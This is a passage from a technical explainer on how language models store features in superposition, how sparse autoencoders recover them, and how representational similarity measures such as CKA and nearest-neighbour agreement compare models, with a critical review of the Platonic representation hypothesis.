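Two dimensions can hold three features, provided that the features rarely occur together. For example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. We read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, which become zero, so all three are correct. If the first two are both present at strength 1, their readings are ½ instead of 1.

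With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, either positive or negative. A huge number of directions can therefore be almost perpendicular to one another, with only slight interference from any one of them. The combined interference becomes a problem when many features are present at once.

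A network may also give some features no direction at all. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 features, with about 50 present in each input. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with clear directions and a group with almost none, although all of them were equally common and equally important. Once the width passed a critical value, every feature had a direction. That critical width grew roughly as

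E log(n/E)

where n is the total number of features and E the average number present. When some features were commoner than others, they got directions first. If large language models behave like this, the concepts most likely to be missing from a small model are the rare ones, which are also the ones a sender might most want to explain.

### What a linear reader can recover

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation h is the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, from a second claim that researchers often treat as the same. Linear accessibility means that a dot product can recover each feature's strength from that sum. If rᵢ is the direction used to read feature i, the reading is

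rᵢ·h = xᵢ(rᵢ·Wᵢ) + Σ xⱼ(rᵢ·Wⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The sum on the right is the interference. A linear reader cannot remove it, because such a reader reads each direction separately. A non-linear reader can estimate the features together. One standard method searches for the set of feature strengths with the smallest total that would produce exactly this activation, so it can identify a faint trace of "orange" as a side effect of "red".

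The difference affects how many dimensions, d, the model needs to store m features when at most k are present at once.

| Reader | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Non-linear | Enough if d grows as k log(m/k) |
| Linear | Enough if d grows as k² log m; necessary for d to grow at least as (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k, the number of features present at once, roughly doubles the dimensions a non-linear reader needs and roughly quadruples those a linear reader needs. Garg and colleagues also prove that giving the linear reader a threshold and a simple activation function doesn't help much.

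The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough also gives a number for a particular model. It uses random directions and reads each feature with the same direction that stores it.

1. Allow an error of at most ε in each reading. If no feature's strength exceeds 1, the interference stays below ε as long as every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k.
2. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than this is at most 2 exp(−d(ε/k)²/2).
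3. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them fails is below m² exp(−d(ε/k)²/2).
4. If that is no more than 1, at least one suitable arrangement exists. This allows m = exp(d(ε/k)²/4) features.

Take d = 4,096, a common size for models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ε = 0.5. An absent feature has strength 0 and a fully present one has strength 1, so we can still tell them apart if the error is below 0.5.

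| Features present at once (k) | Features guaranteed (m) |
|---|---|
| 2 | e^64, or about 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | about 9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 6 | about 1,200 |
| 10 | about 13 |

Orthogonal directions would give 4,096 features with no interference, however many were present. In this calculation, random directions allow more features than that when up to five are present at once, and fewer when six or more are. The formula gives the number one method can guarantee, not a maximum, so a model with ten features present isn't limited to 13. But the lower bound in the first table means that, for any choice of directions, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly quadratically with the number of features present if a linear reader has to work for every possible combination.

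The same paper shows that a feature's storage and reading directions can be almost perpendicular, while different features' storage directions all point nearly the same way. Accurate reading only requires each reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage directions. These arrangements disappear if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. Otherwise, two almost identical storage directions may belong to unrelated features.

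### Typical combinations

The guarantee is so low at k = 10 because it covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps are as large as permitted and shift the reading the same way. With random directions, some overlaps raise the reading and others lower it, so the net error grows roughly with the square root of k. In 4,096 dimensions, ten features at full strength would typically shift the reading of an absent feature by √10/64, or about 0.05, which is a tenth of the permitted error.

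Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a guarantee for this kind of case. Instead of requiring one arrangement to work for every combination, it fixes a combination and accepts a small probability δ of failure over the random choice of directions. If the activation contains no noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

so the dimensions grow only as k log m, even with a linear reader. With the same d and ε as before and a 1% chance of failure, this allows about 10²⁰ features when ten are present, where the worst-case formula gave 13. It allows about 650 million when 20 are present. At 40 the figure drops to about 1,800, so orthogonal directions would again do better. The more forgiving calculation moves the limit on simultaneous features up, but it does not remove it.

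Vompa checked the estimate by simulation, with up to 24 features present and 40,000 trials for each setting. The observed failure rates were close to the predicted ones when failures were rare. But the simulated features had random directions, unlike those in a trained model. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so a model may give them similar directions, and each then strengthens the reading of the other. This helps with ordinary text but could cause errors with "Christmas in July". A sender will often need such unfamiliar combinations to convey a new idea, and average performance on ordinary text is weak evidence of how well they can be read.

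### Measuring the room in real models

The number of directions a real model has room for depends on how much they can overlap. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated this limit from models' token vectors as the average similarity between two tokens plus two standard deviations. Guha assumed that pairs more similar than this are related in meaning or spelling. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the estimate was 0.0645.

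A formula for random directions gives only about 277 at that tolerance. Guha used a computer to push sets of vectors as far apart as possible, fitted a new formula to the results, and estimated about 40 million directions for the same model. The experiment shows that deliberately spaced directions can be packed much more tightly than random ones. The estimate of 40 million is much less certain, because it is extrapolated from experiments with at most 32,000 vectors. A simpler version of the formula fits the data nearly as well and gives about 2 billion.

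Llama's token vectors overlap more than random directions would, by the rule Guha uses to set the tolerance. For 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that rule would give a tolerance of about 0.03, which is lower than Llama's. Guha also argues that trained token vectors must be better packed than random ones, because the model has 32,000 tokens and the random formula allows only 277 directions. But these two counts aren't comparable, because the formula requires every pair to stay within the tolerance, while some pairs of Llama's tokens exceed it.

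The estimate is very sensitive to the tolerance. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million directions to 200 trillion. Guha accepts that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. It is also unknown whether features in later layers can overlap as much as the token vectors can. The geometry leaves room for millions of concepts, but the estimate doesn't measure how many a model has learned.

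### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

To find out what a model has learned, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. For each activation h, the encoder computes a strength fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ) for every dictionary entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries can be inactive.
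3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and c is a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first part of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large strengths, which discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once. λ sets the balance between the two. TopK, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. After training, people or language models read the passages where an entry is most active and try to describe what those passages have in common.

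The usual score for the result is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and both sums run over a set of test activations. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gives a total squared error of 200 and the autoencoder gives 70, it has explained 0.65, or 65%.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

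*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle layer. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

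Some entries behaved much as a concept should. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers raised it to ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another responded to many kinds of error in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. A third responded to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function.

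The researchers also tested for concepts that had no entry. They gave the model a phrase that named something, took the five most active entries on its last token, had Claude describe them, and asked a person to judge whether any description specifically identified the thing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found entries for only about 60% of them. The search could have missed an entry that ranked sixth or had a poor description, but results for other subjects also suggest that entries were missing. Chemical elements, cities, animals and foods were much more likely to have an entry if they were common in the training text. The researchers estimated that finding an entry for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live entries.

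Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary can capture a concept without having a separate entry for it. For example, an entry for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. This supports the dictionary well as a description of what the model knows. It also means that a receiver could combine the entries into far more concepts than there are entries.

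The number of active features also matters, because linear reading has limits. Suppose 300 features were present at full strength, with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and about 3% of absent features would appear more than half present. In a dictionary of 12 million features, that is nearly 400,000 false readings. Real features vary greatly in strength, which reduces the interference, and the 4,096 dimensions are an assumption because Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Still, a large dictionary doesn't guarantee that a simple receiver could tell which 300 features were active.

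### Why entries are not a count of concepts

Researchers partly choose the number of entries. Claude's dictionary with 1 million entries had one entry for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The larger dictionaries also covered subjects that the smallest had missed, with a group of entries about earthquakes, for example. A higher total for the same model therefore reflects both newly found concepts and finer divisions of concepts already found.

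A related fault is that a general entry can stay inactive on some of the cases it should cover. For example, an autoencoder may have one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The specific entry can then activate on "lion" in place of the general one. Anyone who used the general entry as a message would be sending the concept of words that start with L, with some exceptions.

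Training the autoencoder again can also change what it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. An entry counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is generous because it allows matched directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

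Autoencoders trained on Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, shared only 42% of their dictionary entries, and those trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, shared only 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Pooling the dictionaries would therefore keep adding new entries even though the model had not changed. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their entries. Longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder was more consistent than TopK, so part of the instability comes from the training method.

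The entries that failed to reappear had worse descriptions on average, but some had very good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, yet the other dictionary had nothing like it. A clear description therefore does not prove that an entry is one of the model's own units. Heap and colleagues (2025) showed this more clearly by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtaining plausible descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) discusses their work.

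### The case for the autoencoders

Gerasimov and colleagues give the best defence so far. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, and calculated how often each entry in one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

This is much higher than the figures for Pythia and Llama, but the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and tests. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) treats the two tests as separate measures. It is easier to find any sufficiently similar counterpart than to find the same counterpart using both the encoder and the decoder. Gerasimov and colleagues used the easier test, on decoder directions alone.

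The researchers then tested whether the unstable entries mattered. Because these were active less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions. Most of what the autoencoder contributes to those predictions therefore seems to come from the stable entries. The unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

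The directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace, a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole. Similarly, two maps of a town can have grids at different angles and still cover the same streets. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders found the right subspace but not the individual features.

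This convincingly answers the charge that autoencoders produce noise, but it does not make the count of concepts reliable. If several sets of directions describe the same region equally well, the number of entries in any one set reflects the choice of description rather than how many concepts the activation holds. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar view and treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming that it lists the model's true features. For communication, it may be safer to send a position within a stable subspace than the name of an unstable entry, since a receiver with its own dictionary may lack that entry.

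### What the unexplained variance may contain

Claude's dictionaries may leave up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained, but they don't necessarily miss 35% of its concepts. Variance depends on the size of changes in the activation, and a model may encode an important distinction with a small change. The unexplained variance could be mostly noise, or it could include thousands of rare concepts that each contribute very little.

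A high score isn't reassuring either. Vompa trained several kinds of autoencoder on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions to measure how much worse its predictions became.

| Autoencoder | Fraction of variance explained | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Repeated correction, 16 rounds | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
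| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

The fractions of variance explained are almost identical, but the damage to predictions differs by a factor of three, so something in the last tenth of a percent of the variance affects the model's predictions. A few very large components in the activations can dominate the variance, and an autoencoder that copies them well gets a high score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Reports of the fraction of variance explained should therefore also include the effect on the model's output.

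Matching pursuit did best because it finds the strongest entry, subtracts its contribution, and then looks for the next one in what remains. This removes some of the interference that a single linear reading would leave. It is one of the non-linear readers that should do better in theory. Transformers can in principle do similar calculations over several layers, as Vompa notes, so a language model may be able to use features that a standard autoencoder cannot separate. It is not yet clear how much they do this in practice.

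### Autoencoders and simple probes

Each row of a standard autoencoder's encoder is a linear probe with a threshold, but it is trained without labels, and dictionary entries go to whatever most reduces the overall loss. The autoencoder is more useful when no labels exist, and a probe trained on labels is more useful for a concept that already has a name. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, so its activations must encode them somewhere, and someone with enough labelled sentences could try to train a probe for a borough that had no dictionary entry.

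*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a 2026 workshop paper by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail to generalise to new combinations of concepts. Vompa suggests that the limits of linear reading could be the reason. A probe for "red" and a probe for "triangle" might each work well on familiar examples but misread an activation in which red and triangle occur together for the first time.

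## Comparing how two models arrange the same items

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine one model at a time, but communication also depends on how well the receiver's concepts match the sender's. Researchers test this by comparing how each model relates the same items to one another. If both models place "apple" nearer to "pear" than to "hammer", their concepts agree in part. Comparing the numbers in their activations directly wouldn't work, because one model's vectors may have 4,096 dimensions and the other's 2,560, and even models of the same size use their axes for different things.

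### The procedure

1. Choose the items, such as words, sentences or captioned pictures.
2. Run both models on every item and record the activations. A sentence has one activation per token, so researchers usually average them or pick one position.
3. Choose a measure of how alike the two arrangements are.
4. Choose the layers. Some researchers compare layers at the same relative depth, while others try every pair of layers and report the best score.
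5. Compute a null baseline, which is the score the measure gives when the two arrangements are unrelated.

The first step affects the result as much as the models do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it processes, so the models alone probably don't fully explain a similarity score. Two models might arrange animals the same way but legal terms quite differently.

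### Three measures

Suppose that the first model gives item i the activation xᵢ and the second gives it yᵢ, for n items in all.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. We compute the dissimilarity D_X(i, j) of every pair of items in the first model, for example as the distance between their activations, and D_Y(i, j) in the second. Then

RSA = Spearman correlation between D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j), over all pairs with i < j

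Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities, so RSA ignores any difference between the models that leaves that order unchanged, such as one model spreading distant items much further apart.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of dot products. In its linear form, we first subtract each model's average activation from all its activations. We then compute Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ for the first model and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ for the second, and combine them:

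CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Each sum runs over every i and j, including i = j. Rotating a model's space or rescaling all of it equally doesn't change the CKA score, but stretching it along one axis does. The directions in which the items vary most dominate the score, so small differences can have little effect on it.

Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which items are close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in the first model, and N_Y(i) the same set in the second, the score is

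mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

This measure is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. It ignores the neighbours' distances and order, and how all other items are arranged.

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Two models each place six items on a line.

| | Apple | Pear | Plum | Hammer | Saw | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
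| First model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Second model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

CKA is 0.999, because nearly all the variation is between fruit and tools. RSA is 0.73. With k = 1, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0, because no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. All three scores are correct, but someone who reported only one could call the models nearly identical (from CKA) or completely different (from mutual nearest neighbours).

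### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most of the recent debate about these measures concerns the claim by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. Their main argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. They also expect larger models to be better at finding a good shared solution and to favour simple solutions.

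Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks also matched each other more closely in which photographs were neighbours. In the second experiment, vision models processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and language models processed the captions. The researchers compared the two arrangements with k = 10 and reported the result for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely. Language models that more closely matched the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

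If the hypothesis is right, a sender and a receiver with different designs and training data could still share most of their concepts. But the highest agreement between language and vision was 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch was noise or a real difference.

The trend also depended on the procedure. It was very weak when measured with CKA. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Averaging over a caption's tokens gave a clear signal, while using only the last token did not.

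### High scores from unrelated data

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One is by having greater width, the number of dimensions in an activation. Suppose we fill both models' activations with independent Gaussian random numbers, using d dimensions and n items. We can then derive the null baseline for linear CKA in three steps.

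1. The numerator, Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, averages (n − 1)d², even though the two sets are unrelated.
2. Σ Kᵢⱼ² and Σ Lᵢⱼ² each average (n − 1)d(n + d), so the denominator is close to that value too.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives approximately d/(n + d).

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 items, the baseline is 4,096/5,096, or about 0.80. A CKA of 0.80 between two such models may therefore not reflect any similarity between them. At 1,024 dimensions the baseline would be about 0.51, so widening both models would raise the score even if they became no more similar. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 items, the baseline would fall to about 0.04.

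This happens because both tables include each item's similarity to itself. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of a random vector with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another random vector is typically about 64 in size. Both tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike. RSA leaves out the diagonal, so its null baseline stays near zero. Unbiased CKA also removes the diagonal and corrects the remaining terms.

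For mutual nearest neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared per item and n is the number of items. It doesn't depend on the width of the representations. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, it is about 0.01, so a neighbour score of 0.16 is far above chance, while a CKA of 0.80 may not be.

The other source of inflation is the search over layers. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs of layers, and two with 80 layers offer 6,400. The best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. If M is the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of its spread, the expected maximum is at most

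μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Deeper models are usually wider too, so both kinds of inflation tend to affect the same comparisons.

### Calibrating a score

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so d/(n + d) usually overstates their baseline. Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline instead of using this formula.

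1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the second model's items, so that the first model's "apple" might be paired with the second model's "saw". Use the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps at least 200 times with new shuffles.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 scores.
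6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the result is negative.

A perfect score stays at 1, and a score no better than chance becomes 0. For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.82 falls to 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14. Shuffling also requires that the items be interchangeable, so if several come from the same article, the shuffle has to preserve those groups.

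An easy mistake in the third step is to calibrate each pair of layers separately and then choose the best result. This leaves some of the inflation in place, because choosing the best result still favours scores that are high by chance.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, using 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's ability.

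| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Agreement on neighbours barely changed, while most of the trend in the global measures disappeared. The result for linear CKA is less decisive than the one for unbiased CKA because a correlation of 0.45 remains. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, which suggests that the search over layers produced much of its original trend.

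All 204 combinations still showed above-chance similarity on both the global and local measures. But the global scores no longer rose with ability, and that rise had supported the claim of convergence.

The researchers also tested whether the models agreed on how close the neighbours were. They used a form of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs. After calibration, most combinations did no better than chance. They concluded that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on the exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

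### Relational structure and metric geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, so the difference in results could come from either the scale or the use of numbers. The paper separates relational structure (which items are linked) from metric geometry (the numerical distances between them) and measures both at each scale.

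For global relational structure, they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. It resembles the cheapest cable network that reaches every house in a town. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, so the score is

shared links / (n − 1)

This score depends only on which items are linked, not on the length of the links. It was above chance for all of the same 204 combinations and generally rose with the models' size, much as agreement on neighbours did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the combinations.

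To add distances, the researchers gave each shared link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances to a common scale. The parameter τ now sets how closely the two lengths must agree. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

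| τ | Neighbour score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall as τ got smaller, since a smaller τ penalises every mismatch more heavily. Their rise with model size also flattened at both scales, which is better evidence. The same pattern appeared with a different distance measure, and again with videos and text. The researchers conclude that relational structure converges both locally and globally, while metric geometry converges much less.

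The case against exact distances is strong, but the case for global convergence is weaker than it looks. When all distances differ, every item's link to its nearest neighbour belongs to the minimum spanning tree. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the "global" score is partly local, and its close correlation with the neighbour score is unsurprising. The tree is also only one kind of global structure, as You et al. acknowledge.

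Given the metric result, a receiver that interprets a message by its exact distance from known items would often be wrong. A receiver that uses only the nearest known items is more likely to be right, provided that the same items are nearest in both models.

### Fifteen million items

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. They removed near-duplicates because these would have made agreement too easy. Most tests used the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

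| Items searched | Agreement, k = 10 | Agreement, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The two models had shared some neighbours only because nothing closer was available. With more items to choose from, each might find a sensible neighbour that differs from the other's. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

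A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. But Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance is not the right test, because models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. They also checked whether every pair of models would fail this stricter test. Pairs that processed the same kind of data, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

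Agreement between language and vision stayed stable when k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. At a million items, agreement improved with stronger language models when k covered the nearest 1%, but not when k was 10. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the local structure that Gröger and colleagues still found after calibration may be fairly coarse.

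The researchers also checked whether newer models had continued the original trend. They tested 55 language models on the 1,024 pairs and fitted a line to the older ones, relating agreement with DINOv2 to scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The line's predictions for the newer models were less accurate than guessing their average would have been. The trend partly continued on two other tests that were closer to plain text prediction. The researchers used the same vision model throughout, so improving the language and vision models together might still raise agreement.

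### Coarse categories and fine order

Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions leave out too much of the picture, using captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between language and vision models had reached 83 to 92% of the level found between vision models, while RSA had reached only 51 to 58%.

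RSA between the language and vision models was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three largest directions of variation in each model, but 0.55 when they included all of them. Models that processed the same kind of data still agreed on the smaller directions, so those directions were not just noise. Language and vision models therefore share broad categories but arrange much of the detail differently.

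The results are more encouraging for communication between language models. In a comparison of how six language models order captions within a single ImageNet class, models from different families had RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that a language model's failure to match a vision model is poor evidence that it will fail to match another language model.

But those language models all processed the same captions. Two captions that share many words may be close together in almost any language model, including one that has learned little about what the words mean. Shuffling the items doesn't reveal this, because it destroys the match in wording as well as any match in meaning. A stricter test would give one model the original captions and the other paraphrases of them.

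### Directions between items

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, argue that both sides of the debate have compared the wrong thing. They test whether the step from one item to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", points the same way in both models. This requires a shared set of axes, so they first simplify each model's activations and rotate one model's space to fit the other's, using items they leave out of the test.

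Researchers compared 44 language and vision models, representing each concept by the average of its members. A score of 1 would mean the directions were identical.

| Models compared | Steps between concepts | Positions of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Language and vision | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Networks with random weights scored near zero on the steps, so the agreement comes from training. Scores were 0.18 to 0.28 lower for single items than for averaged concepts. Averaging cancels much of the detail in which Koepke and colleagues found the disagreement, so the two studies are compatible.

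Some of the large gap between steps and positions comes from how Shang and colleagues define the two scores. Each position includes the model's overall average activation, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to any concept. A step is the difference between two items, so that average cancels out.

### How context moves a concept

Messages rarely contain a concept alone, and a word's activation changes with its context, as it did for "bank". *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) tested whether models share these changes, using 23 language models from six families with up to 32 billion parameters.

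They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w", and into five others that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or related knowledge. The change for word w in model A is

φ_A(w) = activation in the new context − activation in the neutral one

The single direction that best captured these changes accounted for only about 7 to 15% of their variance. The changes still followed a pattern, with abstract words moving in more varied directions than concrete ones.

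The strongest test was to predict how context would move a word in model B from its relations in model A. The researchers set aside a fifth of the words. For each of these, they found how similar its change in A was to the changes of the other words in A. They then used those similarities, s_A, as weights on the same words' changes in B:

predicted φ_B(w) = Σ s_A(w, v) φ_B(v) / Σ |s_A(w, v)|, summed over the other words v

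If context moves "joy" in much the same way as "grief" in the first model, for example, the prediction for "joy" in the second model gives heavy weight to how "grief" moved there. The predictions matched the size and direction of the real changes better than predictions with shuffled weights, which did about as well as chance. The method needs no fitted map between the models, but it does need the predicted word's change in the first model and a set of words whose changes are known in both.

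Hu and colleagues also used unbiased CKA to compare how the models arrange the words themselves. For most pairs of models, the score stayed above 0.7 through most of the layers. It fell sharply when the contexts were scrambled, and the models were much more similar to one another than to simple word vectors based on which words occur together. These two results suggest that shared word statistics alone don't explain the similarity between models.

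The six families are not fully independent. The three Ministral models come from a larger Mistral model that is also in the study, and the Gemma models learned partly from a larger model's output. Many of the models were probably also trained on some of the same web text. More capable models agreed more with the strongest one, with a correlation of 0.78, but the researchers accept that better or more similar training data could explain this. The result makes communication between current language models more plausible. It is weaker evidence about a model trained on different material, though the others might learn more from such a model.

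### Fine distinctions and rare concepts

All these scores are averages over a set of items, but communication can depend on a few of them. In the pepper example, the receiver could not tell red from orange, and a fault like that would barely change an overall score. Anyone who needs to communicate that distinction should compare the models on many red and orange things and report the result separately.

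Rare concepts can disappear from an average in the same way. Suppose two models share half of each item's neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, except for ten items about an unusual legal doctrine, for which they share none. The overall score is 0.495 instead of 0.5. Most rare concepts probably have no items in the set at all, so the score gives no information about them. Good agreement on common words is a poor guide to agreement on rare concepts, because models are more likely to lack rare features.

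These measures also give the same score whichever model sends, so they can't detect the one-way failures that Almudévar and Ortega found.

A low score can be misleading too. The two models in the fruit and tools example had no nearest neighbours in common, yet a message meaning "fruit" could still pass between them without error. The items and the measure should therefore be exactly as fine as the distinctions the receiver has to make.

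## Translating between representation spaces

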